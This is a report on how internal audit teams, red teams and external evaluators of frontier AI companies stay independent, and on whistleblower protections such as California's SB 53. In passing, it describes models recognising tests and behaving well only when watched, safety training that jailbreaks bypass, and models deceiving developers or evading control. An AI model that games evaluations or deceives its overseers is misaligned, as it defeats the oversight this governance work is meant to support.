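# Independence and information security for internal and external AI auditors and red teams

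## Who checks a frontier AI company from inside and outside

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before it releases one, it needs to know what the model can do and how it behaves. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, in which a researcher gives the model questions or tasks and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure an ability, such as hacking or knowledge of biology. Others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying, and some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a bad result may lead a developer to block some uses of a model, disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Any of these can lose the company money or damage its reputation, so it matters who runs the evaluation and what the company can do to them afterwards.

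### Four kinds of checker

The internal red team consists of employees who attack a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. They can test versions of a model that the public never gets and directly question the engineers who trained it. But the company pays them and can dismiss them, and they can feel pressure even without a threat of dismissal. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* says that internal auditors may show "anticipatory obedience", or go easy on a model because they do not want colleagues to think they are slowing the work down. Apollo, a British external evaluator with a stake in the argument, gave no data for this, but the effect is plausible and would be hard to detect. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said more bluntly that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a keynote recorded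 in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Internal audit is a separate unit that checks the company's risk controls more than the model itself. Its staff might ask whether the red team ran the tests that the safety policy promises, or whether anyone acted on the results. The unit reports to the board of directors as well as to management, which makes it harder for an executive to shelve a finding about his own department, but its staff are still employees of the company they audit.

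An external evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies how far AI systems can carry out work on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. A few evaluators, called embedded evaluators, now work inside a company for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. The developer cannot dismiss external evaluators, but it decides whether to admit them and whether to invite them back. NPR reported that no law yet required developers to admit them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

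Governments run their own institutes, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects them. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the federal framework for testing them before deployment, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* explains.

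No company can dismiss CAISSI's scientists, but the government can, so the institute stays independent of the companies only as long as its superiors in government want it to. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two anonymous former officials told AP that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political superiors could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring prominence and money to the institute, whose $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British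 counterpart receives.

### Five parts of independence

An auditor, whether employee or outsider, is independent to the extent that he or she can choose the questions, reach findings and report them without the audited party being able to punish or block it. That definition is too coarse to hold against a contract or a dismissal. Five narrower questions are easier to answer from documents:

1. Who selects the auditor?
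2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the scope, meaning the questions, the material, the staff to interview and the time?
4. Who controls publication?
5. What happens to someone who brings bad news?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, none of them owned or governed by a frontier AI company, but it leaves the choice among such organisations to the company. Companies can also control which individuals take part. When OpenAI took on four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

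An evaluator can benefit from a company in ways other than fees. The letter rules out any reward that depends on the findings, as well as significant other business between evaluator and company. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, would have trouble meeting the second condition because it also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Access is also valuable to any evaluator that can't work without it. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but NPR reported that it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

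A company can limit what outside evaluators test just by setting a short deadline. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the model Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Such short deadlines are not unusual. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week each. They argue that evaluators can find obvious vulnerabilities in that time but usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

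Companies usually control publication through a redaction right, a contractual power to have passages removed from a report before it appears. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts such a right if it expires after a set time and protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These categories are wide, and a finding about a weak safeguard nearly always touches on security, so much depends on who decides what counts as security. The letter also says evaluators should have a second route, which is to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.

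An employee who reports bad news can lose a job, a promotion or shares, while an outside evaluator can be sued or lose its funding. The letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The five questions do not cover friendships between auditors and company staff. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and most people with the necessary expertise have met. Disclosing such ties helps readers take them into account but does not remove them.

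### How outsiders complement insiders

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the companies' own account of what outside assessors are for. It is a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the practices of its member firms. Internal teams do the basic work in two stages. They first test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, for example whether it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. They then test whether the company's safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outsiders can serve three functions at either stage.

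Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring, usually when a result is close to a threshold. The assessor may also review a test's design, for example by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The broadest form of confirmation reviews the whole argument from test results to the release decision, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger doesn't exist. A reviewer who only reads documents will miss faults that appear only when the test is run.

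The Frontier Model Forum calls the second function robustness. Outsiders test the developer's claims using methods they choose, and a conclusion is more reliable if different methods lead to it. This function includes adversarial testing, where assessors look for inputs that bypass a model's safety training, known as jailbreaks. The Forum concedes that such testing often finds that the training is shallow and harmful abilities are still accessible.

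In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or working hours that the company lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the internal team to use, without examining the company's claims. A developer that hires many outsiders this way could truthfully report that it works with many independent experts, even if nobody outside the company has tested any of its safety claims.

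The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. The companies have an interest in that position, because it keeps the final judgement with them. The position is also correct with regard to knowledge, since an evaluator who arrives for a week cannot learn what staff have picked up over months of training a model. But Apollo Research points out that an external auditor can compare several companies' systems, whereas an internal team can probably work only with its own, and that several audits with unrelated methods catch more than one audit does. The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Evaluator Forum disagree about access, with the former favouring "only the minimum information necessary" for assessors and the latter wanting them to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

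### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the value of deeper access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model tells conservatives and liberals different things.

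An auditor with black-box access can send the model inputs and see its outputs. That is enough to test whether the model answers a question differently when the user mentions their politics. Someone with no access before release would have to rely on the company's own account.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The auditor can then check how close the model came to pandering when its answer looked neutral. If the model gives the pandering answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who samples 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times in ten. Access to the probabilities lets the auditor read that rate directly.

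White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and everything the model computes from them. The auditor can then test whether the model represents the user's politics at all. Casper and colleagues argue that if a classifier trained on the model's internal states cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than any number of answers that show none. A partial view of the internals would not settle the question, because the information could be in a part that the company did not show.

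Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training the model further on the auditor's own data) as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues place its simpler form under grey-box access. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what that includes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need black-box access at a minimum, because it works on any type of model and its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The second reason has weakened, because evaluators now worry that models recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. In a statement quoted by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe no one is watching. A model that behaved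 well only when tested would pass a black-box audit. White-box tools might expose it, though the methods for reading a model's internal states are still imperfect.

Besides access to the model, an auditor also needs information about it and enough time. Charnock and colleagues treat these as three separate dimensions, and they combine model access and information into three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. An auditor with full internal test reports, for instance, could see whether a developer had published only the results obtained with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

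### The conflict between access and secrecy

Auditors need deep access to check a model properly, but that access also gives them secrets they could leak. The probabilities that reveal a near miss can also help a competitor work out the model's size and architecture. A version without safety training shows an evaluator what the model can really do, but it would be just as useful to a criminal. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). A company therefore has an honest reason to refuse deep access, but a company that fears the findings can give the same reason, and the two refusals look the same from outside. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk,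 because developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers. Both Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues expect technical, legal and physical safeguards to keep the danger manageable. They base this largely on fields such as financial auditing and nuclear inspection, where outsiders have handled secrets under established rules for decades, while AI companies and their evaluators are still working out such rules.

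## Internal audit that reports to the board

Most listed companies have an internal audit team that reports to the board. EU law requires banks to have one, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have one too. But *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) found no public sign of such a team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and argued that all three should set one up.

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive, but many of them work part-time and depend on the executives for information. If a launch would help the head of research's career, he has a reason to play down its dangers, and the board may never hear another view. A chief risk officer who reports on the size of the risks doesn't solve the problem, because he is an executive too.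 The head of audit tells the board how far it can trust such reports, for example by pointing out that the method behind them is flawed. In a revised version of the paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett discusses the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, in which directors who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld important information dismissed him and then had to resign themselves. Schuett concedes that it is difficult to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

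*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what to audit, how often, who should do the work, and what the auditors may see.

### How internal audit resists pressure

The internal audit profession's rules are the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They took effect in January 2025 with a new part on the board's duties towards its auditors, as the accounting firm BDO explains in *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*. These rules and Schuett's blueprint for AI companies rely on five elements, each of which blocks a different kind of pressure.

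The charter sets out what the audit team may examine and whom it reports to. The head of audit drafts it and the board approves it. Without a charter, an executive who dislikes an audit could declare the subject outside the team's remit. Schuett recommends a remit that covers all the company's risk management, although a single audit can be as narrow as one pre-launch assessment.

The board, not the chief executive, appoints the head of audit, and it should also name an interim head if the post falls vacant. This prevents the chief executive from picking an ally or leaving the post empty. The board must also control the head's removal, because a chief executive with that power could respond to unwelcome findings by firing the head of audit instead of addressing them.

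The head of audit reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee, on the substance of the work. For everyday administration, the Institute recommends that the head report to the chief executive. The board should meet the head of audit without managers present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. Executives can then dispute a finding but can't soften it or leave it out of the board's papers. The administrative line may still give the chief executive some influence, for instance through performance reviews and expenses. The board therefore approves the audit plan and budget, so that management can't cut an inconvenient team's funding.

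Unrestricted access to records, systems and staff prevents managers from simply withholding evidence. Schuett adds that auditors can enforce this access by reporting any refusal to the board, which takes it up with management. In return, the Institute's rules forbid auditors to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. Findings therefore normally go no further than the board.

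Follow-up prevents management from accepting a finding and then doing nothing. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation, and routine deletion has removed key data before anyone could investigate. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, such as for 90 days. The written finding also records management's response, a deadline and the team responsible, and the auditors need evidence of the fix before they can close it.

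The Institute of Internal Auditors lets the board and senior management agree with the head of audit that one of these conditions is unnecessary, as long as the head documents the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. A head of audit who disagrees can record an objection for the board, senior management and the outside assessor who reviews the audit team's quality, but the objection does not restore the missing condition.

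### The three lines model and the red team

Companies often use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. The first line consists of the teams whose work creates the risk, and they have to manage it. The second line, usually risk management and compliance, supports and challenges those teams. Internal audit is the third line and checks the work of both.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applied the model to AI companies. In the first line, responsibility runs from the leads of individual research projects or products up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The chief risk officer leads the second line. Both lines belong to management, and only internal audit is independent of it. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, especially in finance. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of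 those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

A red team's place in this scheme depends on whom it works for. If it works for the head of research or product, it belongs to the first line, however critical its members are. If it works for the chief risk officer, it belongs to the second line. Only a red team that works for the head of audit has a route to the board that management does not control.

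A head of research who runs the red team decides which versions of the model it may attack and for how long. He also writes its members' performance reviews and decides whether to pass a worrying memo to his superiors, while his own success depends on the launch. Findings can get lost even if he acts in good faith. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and may play down worrying results without realizing it. A chief risk officer's success depends less on any one launch, but he still answers to the chief executive.

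Moving the whole red team into internal audit would create a different problem, because developers need its attacks throughout training to fix weaknesses, and people who helped design a safeguard shouldn't audit it afterwards. Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period for staff who move from safety work to audit. Schuett suggests that internal audit commission its own red team, before or after release, to check whether the developers and risk staff have missed anything. The regular red team can then keep working with the developers, and the board gets an independent check on that team's work.

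### A dangerous finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a red-teamer discovers, two weeks before a launch, that a new model will help an amateur attack a water utility's control system if the user splits the request into harmless-looking steps. She works in the research department of a company with no internal audit. She tells her team lead, who tells the head of research. He replies that her test was unusual and that the company's filters will probably catch such requests, and he may be right about both. He asks her to repeat the test with more samples after the launch. In the summary for the release committee, her finding becomes "some improvement on cyber tasks, mitigated by safeguards", and the chief executive gives the board an even shorter version. Nobody has lied, but no director knows there is anything to ask about. The red-teamer can drop the matter, appeal to someone more senior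 than the head of research, or take it outside the company. She could lose her job for doing either of the last two, and her legal protection would depend on where she works and whom she tells.

In a company with internal audit, she can also take the finding to the head of audit. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers because it is independent of management and keeps sensitive information inside the company. The head of audit can leave open whether the filters would work and check only whether the safety policy requires a further review after such a result, whether anyone carried it out, and whether the committee's summary matches the red team's logs. Two auditors could probably do that in a few days. If they find problems, the head of audit raises them with senior management and, if that isn't enough, must take them to the board. The directors could postpone the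 launch, restrict the model's cyber abilities or go ahead on schedule. If they go ahead, they at least know about the finding, and the auditors keep it open until someone shows them a fix.

Two weeks would not be enough for a full audit. Schuett's example of a single audit takes two to four weeks, and the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight. To have an independent team repeat the test properly, the directors would almost certainly have to postpone the launch.

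The red-teamer gets only indirect protection. She still works for the head of research, who can give her a poor review six months later and cite some other reason. But people he doesn't control have the finding on file, so punishing her would no longer suppress it.

### In-house, shared and outsourced audit

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all of the work, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues call the combination co-sourcing, in which an employee heads the audit team and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. They compare the three arrangements as follows.

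| Arrangement | Independence | Knowledge | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The auditors have a direct line to the board, but outsiders may think the company is marking its own work | The auditors know the systems and the staff, but the company may have to build up audit skills | Secrets stay inside the company's own security |
| Shared | Outside experts take part in the most important audits, which adds credibility | The team combines inside knowledge with specialist skills | The company can reserve the most sensitive material for its own auditors |
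| Outsourced | The auditors look independent, but their firm may also sell the company other services | The firm has long audit experience and can compare companies, but it doesn't know this one well | Sensitive data has to leave the company, or the audit will be limited |

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists, because the company can then adjust the mix of in-house and outside staff as its needs change. For example, the British bank Monzo moved from fully outsourced audit to shared audit and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

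Their judgement on independence is open to question. They rate the risk to independence as low for outsourced audit, although they warn that a firm with consultancy or software to sell has a conflict of interest. Accenture's business ties with Anthropic are one example. A less obvious weakness of shared audit is that outside specialists may endorse conclusions they can't fully check. To protect secrets, the company can have its own auditors inspect the most sensitive evidence and give the specialists only answers that those auditors have validated.

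Under every arrangement, what auditors can judge depends on their access. Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can judge what the company intends to do. They need interviews and incident records to find out what it does, and test results, system logs and sometimes the weights to judge its models. If a company can't give them technical access even under strict security, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

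### Objections and replies

Internal audit can give the board accurate information but can't make it act. Directors may not understand a technical finding, or they may have the same financial interest in a launch as the executives. To address the lack of expertise, Schuett asks auditors to write clearly, avoid jargon and recommend specific action. That helps directors who want to act, but not those who understand the danger and still prefer to launch. Schuett doesn't think voluntary measures will be enough in the long run. In the revised paper, he expects governments will eventually have to regulate frontier AI and may require internal audit.

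The auditors also remain employees. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that staying independent is a constant struggle for any internal audit team. Research in other industries has found auditors who teamed up with management instead of monitoring it. In his 2022 paper, Schuett replies that this depends on how a company sets up the team and whom it hires, and is not inherent to internal audit. He also wants external auditors and independent red teams to complement internal audit. This is a fair defence of having both, but it means internal audit can't replace outside scrutiny.

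A more practical objection is that auditors find it easier to check procedures than models. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit:

- Governance audits examine who makes decisions and whether the board oversees them. They are cheap, need few technical specialists and stay valid the longest.
- System audits test the controls around a model, such as the protection of its weights, the monitoring of its users and the response to incidents. Auditors can borrow many of the methods from ordinary IT audits.
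- Model audits test whether the model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists, can hold up a release and go out of date as people find new jailbreaks.

A company that began with the cheapest audits could get good marks for its paperwork but have little idea how dangerous its models are. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures but failed to patch known vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2017. They answer the objection by combining all three levels, which is also the most expensive option.

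Internal audits can also be too slow. According to the figures Gomez and colleagues use, companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models come out about every 110 days. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan from the summer would have been out of date by then. Gomez and colleagues recommend that companies update the plan during the year, for example every quarter, and automate checks where they can. Automation works better for checking access logs than for judging the quality of a dangerous-capability test.

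Few people know both AI and auditing. In 2023, Schuett suggested that a company train either professional auditors in AI or AI governance experts in auditing, and he favored doing some of each. He suggested that most companies start with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, and expand to between three and five auditors within two years. By 2025 Anthropic had about 1,300 employees, and an audit team of the size he suggested could examine only a few of the company's safety procedures each year.

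Schuett agrees that internal audits can delay launches, which executives may object to. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks internal audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment. But he argues that a delay can be in the company's own interest. He cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023.

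The evidence that internal audit would reduce risks from AI is thin. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, and he counts the scandals and crises that it failed to prevent as weak evidence against it. Internal audit on its own has slightly better support. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but it measured only perceptions and did not cover AI. A separate survey asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team, and 86% agreed, which shows that experts support the idea but not that it reduces risk.

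### What companies say they have now

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, nearly requires internal audit. Gomez and colleagues explain that under commitment 8, a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages systemic risks adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. But the company may choose who makes the assessment, so it can comply without an independent audit team.

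In his revised paper, published in final form in 2024, Schuett still saw no public sign of an internal audit team at any frontier developer, though he said a company might have one under another name. OpenAI had announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company and given its board the power to overrule management on certain safety decisions. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett thought was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. He distinguished these from an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's risk management works. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' governance and compliance with their safety policies as a whole.

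Anthropic has since rewritten its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and includes sections on governance, regular risk reports and external review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the risk reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the directors. This gives the board a formal say in the cases where the company could most easily talk itself into a launch. But a vote alone doesn't give directors an independent source of information, and without one they have to rely on management's account or on the external reviewers.

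Anthropic's employees can also raise concerns. The company's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises confidentiality and says employees need not fear retaliation. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic posted an update to its policy on reporting such breaches.

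AIWI analysed a published version of that reporting policy and found that it covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct falls under separate rules that Anthropic had not published at the time. A red-teamer could therefore use the anonymous channel if the company skipped a test that the scaling policy requires, but perhaps not if it ran the test badly in a way the policy doesn't forbid. The channel also works only if someone notices a breach and is willing to report it, whereas internal auditors would look for breaches. AIWI interprets the policy as letting outside research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel too, so an external evaluator might be able to report a breach without going through the team that arranged the evaluation.

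## Legal protection for staff who report AI risks

Most people who build frontier models work in California, where Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code has long protected employees who report suspected breaches of the law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. But releasing a dangerous AI model may not break any law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives the example of a model that, with a little jailbreaking, provides very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company launches the model anyway and a tester warns the government, Section 1102.5 doesn't protect the tester unless the launch was illegal.

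Other American laws leave similar gaps. No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers, although Congress has protected those in particular industries, such as railways and food production. New York and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers to the public, but most states protect only reports of illegality. Judges also usually let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a clearly established "public policy". LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court would apply that rule to a case, so the rule is little help to someone deciding whether to speak up.

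Supporters of special laws to protect AI whistleblowers argue that only insiders know enough about new models to recognise some of their dangers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites research in other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures may not apply to AI, because fraud breaks a definite rule, while a report about a dangerous model often depends on a test result that experts can dispute.

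### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred former staff from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

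The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

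Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke an SEC rule that requires such agreements to make an exception for reporting securities violations to the agency. Because the rule only protects reports about securities, it usually wouldn't cover a warning about a dangerous model.

OpenAI's retreat did not change the law. LawAI points out that American courts usually let adults sign away their rights, so another company could offer similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep people quiet.

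### Which employees and risks SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Outsiders often can't tell which companies meet the computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers under the law, and OpenAI as the only large one. The number of known developers has probably grown since then.

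SB 53 requires these companies to publish certain safety information and report serious incidents, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. Because these are now legal requirements, Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation. For many employees, these requirements may be the more useful part of SB 53, because it is easier to show that a company skipped a promised test than that its model could cause a catastrophe.

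For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
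- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A red-teamer who tests for dangerous capabilities almost certainly meets the definition. LawAI thinks a court could extend it to anyone with some responsibility for information security, or restrict it to a few members of the safety team. A product engineer who discovers a danger by chance can't know in advance which reading a court will apply.

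The report must also concern a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

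1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions would exclude the red-teamer who found that a model would help an amateur attack a water utility, because a human would direct the attack and LawAI interprets SB 53 as leaving out human-directed cyberattacks of any size. She would be protected only if the company had also broken the law, for example by publishing a misleading account of her results. The conditions would also exclude a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents.

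A covered employee can be wrong about the danger as long as she has "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists, a standard that LawAI regards as favourable to whistleblowers. But she still has to judge whether a new kind of attack could injure 51 people, and LawAI fears that uncertainty about this will put people off reporting.

### How SB 53 handles reports and retaliation

SB 53 protects covered employees who report AI risks to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The head of internal audit could fall into this last group if the job includes assessing such risks. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the protected recipients.

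Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The person who reports receives monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom a report accuses. A quarterly schedule can mean that a warning reaches the board too late. If a red-teamer reports a finding two weeks before a launch, the directors may not hear of it until the model has been on sale for two months.

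LawAI has found that the standards for reporting and for protection are inconsistent. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose belief is sincere but poorly founded may therefore have no claim if the company discovers who she is and punishes her.

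An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed, for example, she first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it need not have been the main reason. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden matters because employers can nearly always name another reason. When OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch, it accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

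The court can also order the company to temporarily stop the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding whether to do so, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Quick relief is valuable to foreign employees, who may lose their visas along with their jobs. Ganz and Koch want whistleblower laws to let these employees stay in the country while they pursue their claims.

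They also want the laws to mention equity explicitly. According to self-reported figures they cite, engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. They think courts would probably let a dismissed employee recover lost equity, but an employee deciding whether to report a risk can't be sure of that.

A company that retaliates faces a fine of at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A successful lawsuit could cost it much more, but an employee has to be willing to bring one. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that SB 53 lacks a proper time limit for claims.

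### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't cover contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier version covered contractors, but legislators removed them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

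LawAI considers the omission serious because frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to do so before the court considered her retaliation claim.

Employment law can protect staff at evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research from their own employer, but not from the developer whose models they evaluate. SB 53 doesn't protect them from the developer either, even when they help with a government investigation. Ganz and Koch therefore want the law to cover organisations that assess critical risks, as well as their employees. For now, these organisations depend on the protections they can negotiate in their contracts.

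### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would protect employees who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law relating to AI
- a security weakness that could let a foreign power or someone else steal AI technology
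- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

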